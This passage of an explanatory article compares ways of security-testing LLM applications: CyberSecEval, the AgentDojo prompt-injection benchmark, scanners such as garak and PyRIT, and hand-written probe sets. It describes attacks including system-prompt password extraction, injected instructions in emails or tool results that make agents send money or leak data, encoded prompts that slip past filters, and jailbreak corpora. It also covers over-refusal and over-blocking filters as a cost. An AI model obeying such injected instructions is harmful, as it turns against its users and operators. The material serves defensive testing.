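| 7. Misinformation | Wrong answers to questions with known answers | Whether anything checks an answer before the application acts on it |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Whether the model reveals its system prompt or tool descriptions | Whether these contain passwords or serve as the only access rule |
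| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the index that an application uses to search documents) | Whether planted documents change the answers | Separation of different customers' data |
| 10. Improper output handling | Whether the model can produce dangerous output, such as a malicious link | The code that displays or runs the output |

Test prompts are most useful for checking injection, misinformation and hidden context, but even there they may be slower than inspection. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover hidden context and to keep passwords out of it. A reviewer can find a password by reading the system prompt, whereas a hundred failed attempts to extract it would not show that it was safe.

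OWASP similarly recommends that developers expect some injection attacks to get past the model and limit what the model can do when that happens. If an assistant can read email but has no tool for sending it, an injected instruction to forward a message fails, whatever the model's ASR. OWASP keeps a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, and Invicti advises teams whose models act through tools to use both lists.

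### CyberSecEval from 2023 to 2026

Meta's CyberSecEval is a public test suite that covers several of these risks, and its contents have changed a great deal over four versions. The first version, *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), tested whether coding assistants suggest insecure code and whether models help with cyberattacks. Even when a programmer with no harmful intent asks for something ordinary, a model can supply code that an attacker could later exploit.

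To find such code, Bhatt and colleagues built the Insecure Code Detector, a set of 189 rules that match bad patterns, such as a call to a function known to be unsafe. The rules cover 50 insecure practices in eight programming languages. The researchers ran the detector over a large body of open-source code and turned the matches into two kinds of prompt. A completion prompt contains the ten lines before an insecure practice, and the target must continue the code. For an instruction prompt, a language model describes the original code in plain language, and the target must write code from that description. The detector then checks the target's code, and the score is the share of responses in which it finds no insecure practice.

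People also labeled 50 responses in each language by hand. Of the responses that the detector flagged, 96% were insecure, but it caught only 79% of the insecure ones. Across seven models, it flagged an average of 30% of responses. If those rates hold, the true share of insecure responses was about 36% (0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79).

A fixed set of rules gives the same verdict every time, while a language model may not. But because the same rules choose the prompts and mark the answers, the benchmark leaves out every insecure practice that no rule covers. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, acknowledge that the benchmark checks for obviously insecure practices and misses subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, in *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, also find the suite's main drawbacks in this part. A model could also pass by writing useless code,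 so Bhatt and colleagues measured how closely each response resembled the original code. They found that models that were better at coding tended to produce more insecure code, and speculate that these models had learned more of both the good and bad habits in their training data.

The rest of the first version is a refusal test. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, the researchers combined them into full requests, and a language model elaborated on each request. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. A string match identifies refusals. For the remaining responses, one language model explains what the response would mean for an attack, and another classifies the response as malicious or not. The tested models complied with just over half of the requests.

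*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added tests of an application's own instructions. Each injection test consists of a system prompt, an input and a question for the judge. The system prompt might tell the model to keep a password secret. The input uses one of 15 techniques to try to override that rule, and the judge is asked whether the response contains the password. Some injections involve an obvious harm, while others only break a rule, for example by getting a teaching assistant to talk about something off topic. Between 26% and 41% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. The tests leave out attacks that develop over several turns and attacks optimised by a program.

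The second version also tests models that can run the code they write. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 malicious-code corpora, counts 500 prompts for this test, 100 in each of five categories such as escaping the isolated environment where the code runs. In 2024 the models complied with 13% to 47% of these prompts. The review adds that Bhatt and colleagues report no statistic for agreement between raters, so readers can't tell how often two people would disagree about a response.

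Security staff ask many legitimate questions that resemble an attacker's. A network administrator, for instance, may want to scan the company's own machines for open ports. Bhatt and colleagues therefore added a false refusal rate, which measures how often a model refuses such questions. In 2024, many models could answer these borderline questions while still refusing most requests for help with an attack.

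The third version, from July 2024, covers eight risks. Wan and colleagues at Meta class four of them as risks to applications and their users: prompt injection, insecure code, abuse of code interpreters and help with cyberattacks. The other four are risks to third parties, and their tests measure how well a model can write phishing messages, assist a human hacker, carry out an attack alone or exploit flaws in software. A model that does badly on these capability tests may still be a poor choice for a bank's assistant, because it could follow any instruction it finds in a document. On prompt injection, Llama 3 405B failed 22% of the tests and the smaller Llama 3 8B failed 19%, so size offered little protection. Meta also found that its filters reduced the risk. It built the models, the filters and the benchmark, but outsiders can check the claim because it published the automated tests.

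CyberSecEval 4, the latest version, puts more weight on defence. Meta (2025) introduced AutoPatchBench, which tests how well a system repairs 136 flaws in real C and C++ programs. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, adds questions about malware and threat reports. Meta still lists the older tests in the suite. A CyberSecEval 4 result could therefore describe how well a model repairs software or how easily it reveals a password, so a buyer needs to know which test produced it.

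### Recent CyberSecEval results

Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* is an adaptation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Its April 2026 results cover four OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detector flagged 33% to 49% of responses to instruction prompts and 33% to 44% of completions. Each model refused at most one of 17 harmless security questions. On requests for help with cyberattacks, the judge marked one to eight of each model's 23 responses as malicious.

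These samples are too small to rank the models. Inspect Evals ran only 45 of the 1,916 instruction prompts to save money, so the difference between 33% and 49% could easily be chance. It also reports "accuracy" of 9% to 22% on 23 injection prompts without specifying whether a high figure is good. The models failed about four-fifths or more of the injections if accuracy means resistance, as it does in the cyberattack test, but resisted about that many if it means successful attacks.

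Inspect Evals presents the run as a check that the software works and advises against treating it as a leaderboard. Ten days after the run, the maintainers fixed a fault in the phishing test that had recorded some verdicts as zero because the judge put extra text or formatting around them. In January 2026, Inspect Evals had also removed duplicate prompts from its copy of the second version, so injection scores from before and after that change are based on different sets of prompts.

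*PurpCode* (2025) reports that code from three 2025 models, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, passed 65% to 68% of the time on CyberSecEval's instruction prompts. About a third of responses were therefore insecure, much as in 2023, although models had become far better at coding. The ranking depends on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than o4-mini on CyberSecEval (68% against 65%) but worse on CodeLMSec (64% against 68%), which uses a different code analyser.

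### Attacks that arrive through a tool

CyberSecEval's injection tests evaluate only the text of a reply. To test an email assistant, researchers also need an inbox, tools and a way to see what the assistant did with them. BIPIA, an early benchmark of indirect injection, plants instructions in documents and checks how a model without tools answers questions about those documents. InjecAgent adds tools, but only for a single step. As Debenedetti and colleagues explain, it gives the model one tool result containing an attack, so it does not test whether the model would have called that tool or could finish the user's task.

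AgentDojo, their own benchmark, simulates the whole application. It has four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a *state*, which consists of the emails, files, bookings or accounts that the agent's tools can read and change. A *user task* is an ordinary instruction, such as paying a bill, and an *injection task* is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker. One test case runs as follows:

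1. The software loads the state and inserts the attack where an outsider could have written it and where the agent will read it while doing the user's task.
2. The agent receives the user's instruction and a list of tools.
3. It calls tools, reads the results and continues until it finishes.
4. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

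Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment, giving 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 test cases. The benchmark had over 900 test cases by June 2026, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The 629 cases in the first version cover only 27 attacker goals, so a weakness to one goal affects 16 to 40 results.

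The benchmark reports three measures:

- usefulness without attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes
- usefulness under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker
- targeted ASR, the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

The first results are dated, but they show why all three measures are necessary. In 2024 no model completed more than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and most lost 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often accepted the injected instruction but failed to carry it out, so a low ASR can be a sign of incompetence. AgentDojo partly addresses this by also running each injection task as an ordinary user request to check whether the agent can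 do it.

The wording of the attack also mattered. The standard attack addresses the model and the user by name. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases with the right names, but in only 23.7% when it used another model's name. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised success by roughly a further 10 points. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers can keep adding attacks, because developers can easily build a defence that stops one known attack and little else. The main argument for shared benchmarks is that their results can be compared, but two ASRs from AgentDojo are comparable only if the attacks were the same.

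### Checking the state of the environment

AgentDojo checks the simulated data for changes, such as a money transfer that the attacker wanted. This is firmer evidence than a judgement of the agent's reply, because an agent may write that it ignored a suspicious message after it has already sent the payment. A language model acting as judge would also have to read text that may contain the injection, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a strong attack could take over the judge as well.

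State checks still detect only what their author thought to look for, and they may count a partly successful attack as a complete failure. One injection task in the travel environment counts as successful only if the model both books an expensive hotel and emails the user's personal details to a stranger. GPT-4o never did both, so the ASR was 0%, but it often did one of them, and emailing the details alone would harm the user.

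Some attacks leave the state unchanged. For example, a hotel listing might contain an instruction to recommend that hotel above all others. The user would get bad advice, but the software would find no unauthorised booking or message. The check of the user's task may catch this if it also examines the agent's answer. A record of the agent's tool calls can help detect other cases, such as an attempted payment that failed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which tested 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo, uses both the final state and the tool calls to decide whether an attack succeeded.

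### What a defence costs

A defence can reduce attacks by making the agent less useful. In a hypothetical example, a company tests its agent on 100 ordinary tasks and 200 attacked ones, then adds a filter that stops the agent whenever a tool result looks suspicious.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness without attack | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Usefulness under attack | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
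| Targeted ASR | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The filter cuts the ASR by five-sixths, but it also raises the agent's failure rate on ordinary tasks from 20% to 40%. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, then over 10,000 tasks the filter prevents two or three successful attacks and causes about 2,000 more tasks to fail. That trade-off might be good for an agent that can empty a bank account and terrible for one that only books meeting rooms.

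The middle row shows what Debenedetti and colleagues call the untargeted attack success rate, which is the share of attacked tasks that an attacker spoils by either taking over the agent or making it fail. This rate matters when an attacker only wants to cause disruption. The filter raises it from 40% to 55%, because planting some suspicious text is enough to stop the agent. A company that reported only the targeted rate would miss this increase.

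Real defences differ in how they affect a model's usefulness. In the 2024 tests, a detector much like the invented filter raised too many false alarms and made GPT-4o considerably less useful. Several other defences slightly improved its performance on ordinary tasks, perhaps because they repeated or stressed the user's instructions. One of the most effective defences made the model choose its tools before it read any outside text, which cut the ASR to 7.5%. For example, an agent that has chosen only a tool for reading email can't send email. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, and the method fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

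Newer benchmarks contain more of these difficult cases. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with longer tasks involving shopping, the code-sharing site GitHub and daily life, in which the agent must revise its plan as it works. Some of the outside text the agent reads contains instructions that help with the user's task, so a defence that ignores every instruction in a document would block the attacks in AgentDyn but fail many of its tasks.

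## The case for automated scanners

A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks needs a test it can repeat just as often. Its security team may have no one who has trained a language model, and usually doesn't know in advance which weaknesses the chatbot has. Scanner developers argue that a program with a large stock of known attacks suits such a team better than a benchmark.

Derczynski and colleagues made the case for automated scanners in their 2024 paper on garak, a scanner that was already available in 2023. When they wrote the paper, testing a language model depended heavily on individual skill. Experienced red-teamers were scarce and learned about new attacks mostly through Twitter and Discord, and much of the attack code that researchers published needed substantial changes before it would run on another model. Conventional security teams already had Metasploit, an open collection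 of exploits that anyone can contribute to. Derczynski and colleagues wanted a similar tool for testing language models, one that non-experts could run. The stated aim on the project's website is to "lift the LLM security poverty line".

Derczynski and colleagues object to ranking models. Benchmark writers have to know which failures they are looking for and which attacks cause them, but a security team often needs to find that out. A published benchmark also loses value as developers fix the failures it lists and attackers move on to others. And if an operator has no policy against some kind of content, they argue, a model that produces it may be behaving badly but does not have a security problem. They picture a grid of attack methods and possible weaknesses, and a scan shows where on the grid a target tends to fail. They consider it "pointless" to treat the results as a benchmark.

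The case for scanners is much stronger when they find failures than when they find none. If a scan finds a real leak, the team can fix it, whether or not the prompts were a representative sample. A clean scan covers only the attacks it tried, and Derczynski and colleagues accept that garak can't comprehensively assess any model's security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, quotes NVIDIA as using garak for "a highest-priority assessment of models before release", with far more coverage than manual testing allows. It still gives NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders, because that criterion requires experts to look for kinds of risk that nobody has considered yet.

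Some researchers use garak for rankings anyway. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) ran 35 probes on six models, with three samples per probe, to compare reasoning models with others.

### The parts of garak

garak has four main components:

- A *generator* connects the scanner to the target. It can load a model on the user's own computer, call a commercial model or send text to almost any web service, so a team can scan a finished application with its filters in place.
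- A *probe* supplies the prompts for one kind of weakness.
- A *detector* is garak's name for a judge. Besides string matches and trained classifiers, garak has one that looks up the software packages that a model recommends and reports any that don't exist, since an attacker could register the name and fill the package with malicious code.
- A *buff* changes prompts on their way to the target, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

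Another part of the program, the harness, decides which probes to run and passes each response to the detectors that the probe's author recommended.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probes, most containing one to five probes. Some don't concern security, such as a set that tests whether a model wrongly denies that a number is prime. A user who reads only the total number of failures could mistake math errors for security vulnerabilities.

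### One probe from prompt to score

An attacker may try to get an instruction past a filter by encoding it and asking the model to decode it. garak's encoding probes test whether a target can be used in this way:

1. The probe encodes a stored piece of text and adds a request to decode it.
2. The generator sends each prompt to the target ten times by default, because the response may vary.
3. The detector searches each response for the decoded text and records a hit if it finds it.
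4. garak logs every prompt, response and verdict, and copies the hits to a separate log. Its summary gives the number of responses and the number that passed. A single hit is enough to mark the result as a failure.

At the default setting, each of the 84 prompts runs ten times, producing 840 responses. The repeats help catch occasional failures but don't test any new prompts. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

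A hit from this probe is a fairly modest finding. In one example from Derczynski and colleagues, taken from a scan of GPT-3.5, the encoded text was harmless, and the hit showed only that the model could decode the text and would repeat it. Less capable models may pass because they can't decode the text. In garak's own sample results, ChatGPT is much more susceptible than an early GPT-3 model, which failed on only two encodings. The GPT-3.5 scan logged 11,426 hits, so a team needs a way to choose which ones to read.

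garak's HTML report helps by listing the probes with the highest failure rates first. This works only if the detectors are accurate, because a detector that wrongly flags many harmless responses will push its probe to the top of the list.

The report also compares the target with other models. The developers explain in garak's *Calibration* that they run the probes on a reference set of recent models and calculate

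Z = (target's pass rate − mean pass rate of the reference models) / standard deviation.

The reference set includes small, medium and large models, with at most two from any provider. Most are open-weight models because these are easiest to test. Suppose a target passes 60% of the time on a probe where the reference models average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Its Z-score is +2, and garak rates anything above +1 as much better than average. The Z-score is useful for choosing between models, but the target's exposure to attack depends on its own pass rate, and in this example the attack still works 40% of the time.

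garak can reduce a scan to one number from 1 to 5. It grades each result on both the pass rate and the Z-score and keeps the worse grade. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of the two most important tiers of probes, and counts the top tier twice as much as the second. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to low grades, so grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 2.5 instead of 4. However, garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on this number instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions".

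They also warn that garak scores are not stable over time. An unchanged target will probably score worse on a newer version of garak, so users should compare scans only if the version and settings are the same. This complicates checking every release. If a team updates both garak and its chatbot in the same month and the score falls, either update could be the cause. The team has to either rescan the old chatbot with the new garak or keep using the old garak and miss the new attacks.

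### Where the attacks come from

Most of garak's stored prompts come from published research. They include 666 jailbreaks that researchers collected from online communities, prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset that are especially likely to draw toxic replies, and successful attack text from earlier runs of optimisation methods such as GCG. They also include Do-Not-Answer, the public refusal benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

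Garak's Do-Not-Answer probe repeats the benchmark of the same name, so doing well on both amounts to passing the same test twice. Using a second scanner may not help much either. The pkg.go.dev page for Augustus, a newer scanner, lists attacks that include Do-Not-Answer, RealToxicityPrompts and several other sets also found in garak.

The maintainers' rules for new probes also favour known attacks. Garak's *Writing a Probe* requires a probe to be novel, substantial and backed by a research article or experiments showing that it works. Some rule is necessary because every added probe makes scans slower and more expensive for all users. But by the time an attack has been through this process, model developers have often had a chance to train against it.

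Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that a fixed set of prompts "rots" as developers fix the failures it exposes, until a high score reflects very little of what attackers currently do. One remedy is to generate new attacks during the scan. garak can run GCG and similar methods against the user's own model, although this is slower than replaying stored results. It also has an attack generator that reads the target's latest reply and writes the next message. The generator is a small GPT-2 model that Derczynski and colleagues trained on conversations in which people had provoked toxic replies.

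In 2024 this simple method drew toxic text from all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. But the training conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset that many developers had already used to make their models safer, so even these new attacks were partly out of date. Derczynski and colleagues designed the generator so that users could retrain it on successful attacks from their own scans. By mid-2026 garak had reached version 0.15.0 and was maintained by NVIDIA and outside contributors. Its developers still described the generator as a prototype that could target only toxicity.

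### Scanners that write their own attacks

Other scanners depend much more on generated attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT uses one language model as the attacker and another as the judge. The attacker receives a goal and writes a message to the target, and the judge decides from the reply whether the attack has succeeded. If it hasn't, the attacker tries again with the conversation so far, until it succeeds or reaches a limit. The user can edit the instructions for both models and can choose a yes-or-no verdict, a rating from 1 to 5 or a score between 0 and 1. PyRIT can also have another model check the judge. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) adds that PyRIT can convert text prompts into audio, images and video.

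Giskard, from a French company of the same name, starts from a description of the application. For most of its generated tests, one language model turns the description into a list of requirements that the application should meet, a second writes prompts that might make the application break them, and a third judges the responses. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that organises workshops. A general corpus is unlikely to include anything about workshops, so tests written for the application have an advantage. However, a rule that the user leaves out of the description may go untested.

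Promptfoo has plugins, which generate prompts for a type of failure, and strategies, which change how those prompts reach the target, for example by encoding them or spreading them over several turns. Users list the tests they want in a configuration file and can rerun it whenever their application changes. Basic scanning is free. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that promptfoo has to earn money from dashboards, team features and continuous monitoring because garak already offers scanning for free.

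Generated attacks can suit an application better than stored ones and are harder for a developer to train against, but they are also harder to repeat. If a scanner writes new prompts each time, a higher failure rate may only mean that the new prompts were better. Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu recommend garak to teams that manage many different applications and want a ready-made tool. They recommend PyRIT to teams with the skill to write and adjust their own instructions, and Giskard to users who want tailored tests without much manual work.

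garak is also moving some way towards tailored tests. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature, still experimental in July 2026, that separates the technique of an attack from the behaviour it is meant to produce. A user can try one technique on many behaviours, or many techniques on the one behaviour that matters to the application. garak also checks whether the target shows the behaviour when nobody attacks it, which gives a baseline for judging the attacks.

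### The Fujitsu comparison

Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on the same four models, using about 5,000 prompts in all. They believed this was the first hands-on comparison of such tools. They also labelled 1,045 responses by hand to measure how often each scanner's judge was wrong.

The table gives the ASR each scanner reported, followed by the margin of error, in percentage points, that Brokman and colleagues calculated for it. Most figures are rounded to the nearest whole number.

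| Scanner and type of attack | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 73 ± 17 | 39 ± 11 | 59 ± 16 | 55 ± 17 |
| garak, optimised text | 41 | 48 ± 0.1 | 36 ± 0.1 | 51 ± 0.1 | 50 ± 0.2 |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 23 ± 26 | 21 ± 15 | 25 ± 13 | 11 ± 13 |
| garak, harmful code | 252 | 74 ± 18 | 46 ± 17 | 82 ± 15 | 65 ± 15 |
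| PyRIT, jailbreak | 310 | 8 ± 0.01 | 7 ± 0.03 | 30 ± 16 | 9 ± 9 |
| PyRIT, several turns | 20 | 31 ± 0.1 | 9 ± 23 | 19 ± 0.2 | 45 ± 17 |
| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 57 ± 11 | 10 ± 13 | 18 ± 7 | 8 ± 3 |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 40 ± 9 | 20 ± 16 | 16 ± 0.2 | 26 ± 11 |
| CyberSecEval, insecure or harmful code | 757 | 10 ± 19 | 14 ± 18 | 14 ± 19 | 20 ± 20 |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreak | 251 | 51 ± 13 | 45 ± 11 | 47 ± 12 | 49 ± 14 |

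The attack success rate (ASR) of jailbreaks against GPT-4o was 8% with Giskard and 55% with garak. Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak has the most effective attacks, but their figures can't really establish this, because each scanner used its own judge to count successes, and a lenient judge makes attacks look more effective. The scanners' attacks also have different goals.

The largest margin of error was garak's 26 points for Command R, which exceeds the 23% attack success rate it applies to. Brokman and colleagues equate this margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They found PyRIT's judges the most reliable overall.

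Two examples show how judges went wrong. One garak jailbreak tells the model to adopt a persona and begin its reply with the persona's name and a colon. A model adopted the persona but omitted the colon, and the detector recorded that it had resisted. Giskard made the opposite mistake when a model properly refused to help someone break into a school's computers. The judge marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't offer the user a way to report problems. The model that writes Giskard's requirements had included this one, even though the assistant was described as working without any outside mechanism.

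The margins themselves call for some caution. For garak's optimised attacks, Brokman and colleagues labelled 60 responses from a different probe, which asks a model to print standard test strings for virus and spam filters. String matching can hardly misjudge these responses, which probably explains why the margins are close to zero. For context and continuation, garak's main probe tests whether a model will complete a slur, but the 90 labelled responses came from two other groups of probes, including one called Misleading. The well-known 26% may therefore be weak evidence about the detector that judged most of those 2,852 prompts.

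Brokman and colleagues also left out any response that was ambiguous or a matter of opinion, so error rates in ordinary use are probably higher than theirs. The margins account only for the judges' mistakes, not for sampling error. PyRIT's 19 ± 0.2 for Mistral Small comes from 20 prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

### What has changed since 2024

The comparison covers versions from the second half of 2024, including garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, so the figures shouldn't guide anyone's choice of scanner today. For example, garak has since added confidence intervals for ASRs in version 0.14.1, according to the review site AppSec Santa.

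The developers now also test garak's detectors on labelled responses. In garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, they explain that they measure precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real, and recall, the share of real hits that it finds. They rank detectors by the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This is an improvement, and users can look up the results before they trust a detector. But the developers have not evaluated every detector, and language models supplied some of the labels. The ratings are also generous. A detector with precision and recall of 65% counts as "good", although it misses 35% of the failures and 35% of its alarms are false.

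No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of all four scanners. The closest is *When Scanners Lie* by Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), which also comes from Fujitsu but tests only garak. They ran 25 categories of attack from garak 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored the same responses both with garak's default detectors, most of which use fixed rules, and with Grok 4.1, a language model given a general description of a successful attack.

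The judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those. Disagreement was lowest for the continuation attacks, at 1.3%, and highest for Misleading, at 97%. This supports the suspicion that the 26% margin from 2024 was due more to the Misleading probe than to the continuation attacks that appear beside it.

The Misleading probe presents the model with a false claim and asks it to elaborate. In 2024, garak judged at least some of the responses with a detector that counts a hit unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. The list of phrases comes from old ChatGPT conversations. A newer model that corrects the claim in its own words could therefore be counted as accepting it, which may account for much of the disagreement.

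Erez and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-5.2, to decide which of the other two was right. Measured against GPT-5.2's verdicts, replacing the judge in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. They checked GPT-5.2 against some human labels, but most of the evidence is one language model's agreement with another. A general description of success may also not suit some probes. When a model decodes a harmless string, garak correctly records a success for its encoding probe, but a judge that checks for harm would not. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from different definitions of success, which a better detector wouldn't resolve.

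### Testing scanners on planted weaknesses

Labelled responses can show whether a detector recognises a failure, but not whether the scanner's prompts would have caused it. If the prompts trigger a weakness half the time and the detector flags 80% of the resulting failures, the scanner finds the weakness only 40% of the time. Measuring that rate requires running the scanner on targets with known weaknesses.

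*OpenAnt* (2026) notes that two public test suites, Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, have for more than a decade been standard tests for conventional security tools that analyse source code. The OWASP Benchmark consists of many small test cases for web security, some with a real flaw and others that only look flawed. A tool's true positive rate is the share of real flaws it reports, and its false positive rate is the share of safe cases it wrongly reports as flawed.

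The safe cases are essential because a tool that flags everything would find every flaw. *RealVuln* (2026), a newer test of code scanners, has 796 hand-labelled findings from 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects, and 120 traps for false positives. It cites a report in which 91% of 2,166 findings from code scanners were noise. *RealVuln* also notes that several companies have published benchmarks of their own tools under conditions they controlled.

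A similar test for language-model scanners could use pairs of applications, one with a weakness and one without. In one pair, both assistants might have the same instructions, but only one would have a password in its system prompt. In another, one assistant might follow instructions it finds in documents, while the other ignores them. Suppose that, across 40 pairs, scanner A reports weaknesses in 32 of the flawed applications (80%) and 20 of the sound ones (50%), while scanner B reports them in 24 (60%) and 2 (5%). Scanner A finds more of the flawed applications but also raises more false alarms. A team with plenty of time to check reports might still prefer A.

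As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for scanners that send prompts to a language model. *SkillSecurer* (2026) comes closest. It plants prompt injections in *skills*, which are files of instructions that an AI agent can load, and compares how well its own scanner and tools from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent detect them. It counts a failed scan as a miss and checks whether the evidence a scanner reports is about the planted injection or something unrelated in the file. But these scanners look for the attack in a file, so they don't have to provoke a failure in a running model.

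garak does come with two dummy targets, one that always returns an empty reply and one that repeats the prompt. They help programmers to check that a new probe or detector runs, but they are too simple to represent an application with a hidden flaw. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates an attack tool by having experts check a sample of its findings, and by testing whether each failure happens again. Both are worthwhile, but neither can reveal what the tool missed.

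Brokman and colleagues have proposed a shared platform where developers would submit scanners for testing. They also want regulators to set minimum standards, so that developers couldn't claim a scanner detects a type of weakness unless its judge was accurate enough on that type. The proposal would address inaccurate judges, but it would not show whether the attacks work unless the tests included planted weaknesses.

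One difficulty is that weaknesses in language models are rarely all-or-nothing, as they are in code. Even the sound version in a pair may fail once in a thousand attempts, and a scanner that reports this failure is correct. The designers would need to measure how often each application fails before using it as a test, or build in flaws and protections that work every time, such as a tool that the application either has or lacks.

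The test would also need updating. *OpenAnt* warns that language models may have seen the older code benchmarks in training, and that details in artificial examples can give away the type of flaw. Scanners that use language models as attackers or judges could gain the same unfair advantage from a public set of flawed applications.

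## The case for probe sets written by hand for one application

An online shop might let its assistant refund up to $50 without an employee's approval. Public benchmarks have no prompts about that limit, and a scanner can test it only if somebody describes it. Many security practitioners think an application's most damaging failures involve rules like this one, so they write probes based on what the application can do.

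Microsoft's AI Red Team bases its case on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, completed by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures only harms that people have already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort but can find new kinds of harm and harms that matter only in one setting. For example, the same model might help a novelist or summarise patients' records for a hospital. Errors are far more dangerous in the hospital, but a benchmark of the model gives one score for both uses.

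Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the damage a failure could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Testers can also use this approach to decide what to leave out. For example, there is no point in sending encoded prompts to a small model that can't read encoded text, although a stock scan may send hundreds.

Some attacks only work on the whole application. In one Microsoft operation, testers handwrote prompt injections in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted another handwritten injection that made the model write a script calling those functions, and running the script exposed users' private data. A test of the model alone couldn't have found the problem, because the functions and data belonged to the application.

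The team also plays ordinary users, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it. Most research, however, assumes a hostile user.

These lessons come from Microsoft's testing of its own products. They include five case studies but no count of the failures that a benchmark or scanner would have missed. They also aren't an argument against automation, since Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand and its testers rely heavily on their own scanner, PyRIT.

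Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from a Singaporean project that tested applications already in use, observes that most testing covers the safety of models rather than the reliability of finished applications. The Generative AI Profile from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that current tests may not match the settings in which people use a system. OWASP's *AI security testing* gives the most practical advice, which is to tailor stock attacks to any application that is more than a general chatbot. For a car dealer's chatbot, for example, a quoted price may be an unacceptable output.

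### Building a set for a refund assistant

Suppose the shop's assistant reads emails and attachments, looks up orders, replies to customers and issues refunds. It may refund up to $50 per order by itself, and only to the card that paid. Its testers begin with three lists:

- *Assets:* the shop's money, customers' records, the assistant's internal instructions and customers' safety.
- *Entry points*, where outside text reaches the model: the text of an email, an attachment, the delivery note that a customer types when ordering, and a series of emails in one conversation.
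- *Forbidden outcomes:* a refund that breaks the rules, disclosure of another customer's data, disclosure of the internal instructions, and dangerous advice.

Four entry points and four outcomes make 16 pairs, and the testers should write at least one probe for each.

Every probe also needs a harmless control, a similar email that the assistant should handle normally. Otherwise an assistant that never gave anyone a refund would score very well. NIST (2025) used the same principle in ARIA, a pilot evaluation of three kinds of chatbot. An application violated a guardrail if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. An assistant for television viewers could fail by giving away the end of a series or by refusing to say what else its actors had appeared in.

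The testers then define a failure they can observe. OWASP recommends pairing each input with its own detection method, preferably one that checks what the application did rather than one that searches its reply. In one of its examples, an attacker submits a support ticket containing a hidden instruction to retrieve a database password. The check detects a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside.

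Testers can detect leaked text by planting a marker string, an invented code that appears nowhere else. A marker is more precise than OWASP's other example, which counts any series of digits as a leaked phone number and so would flag an order number. However, a model could reveal part of a record without the marker, so testers should plant one in each sensitive field.

The table describes six of the probes.

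| Probe | What counts as a failure | Harmless control | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
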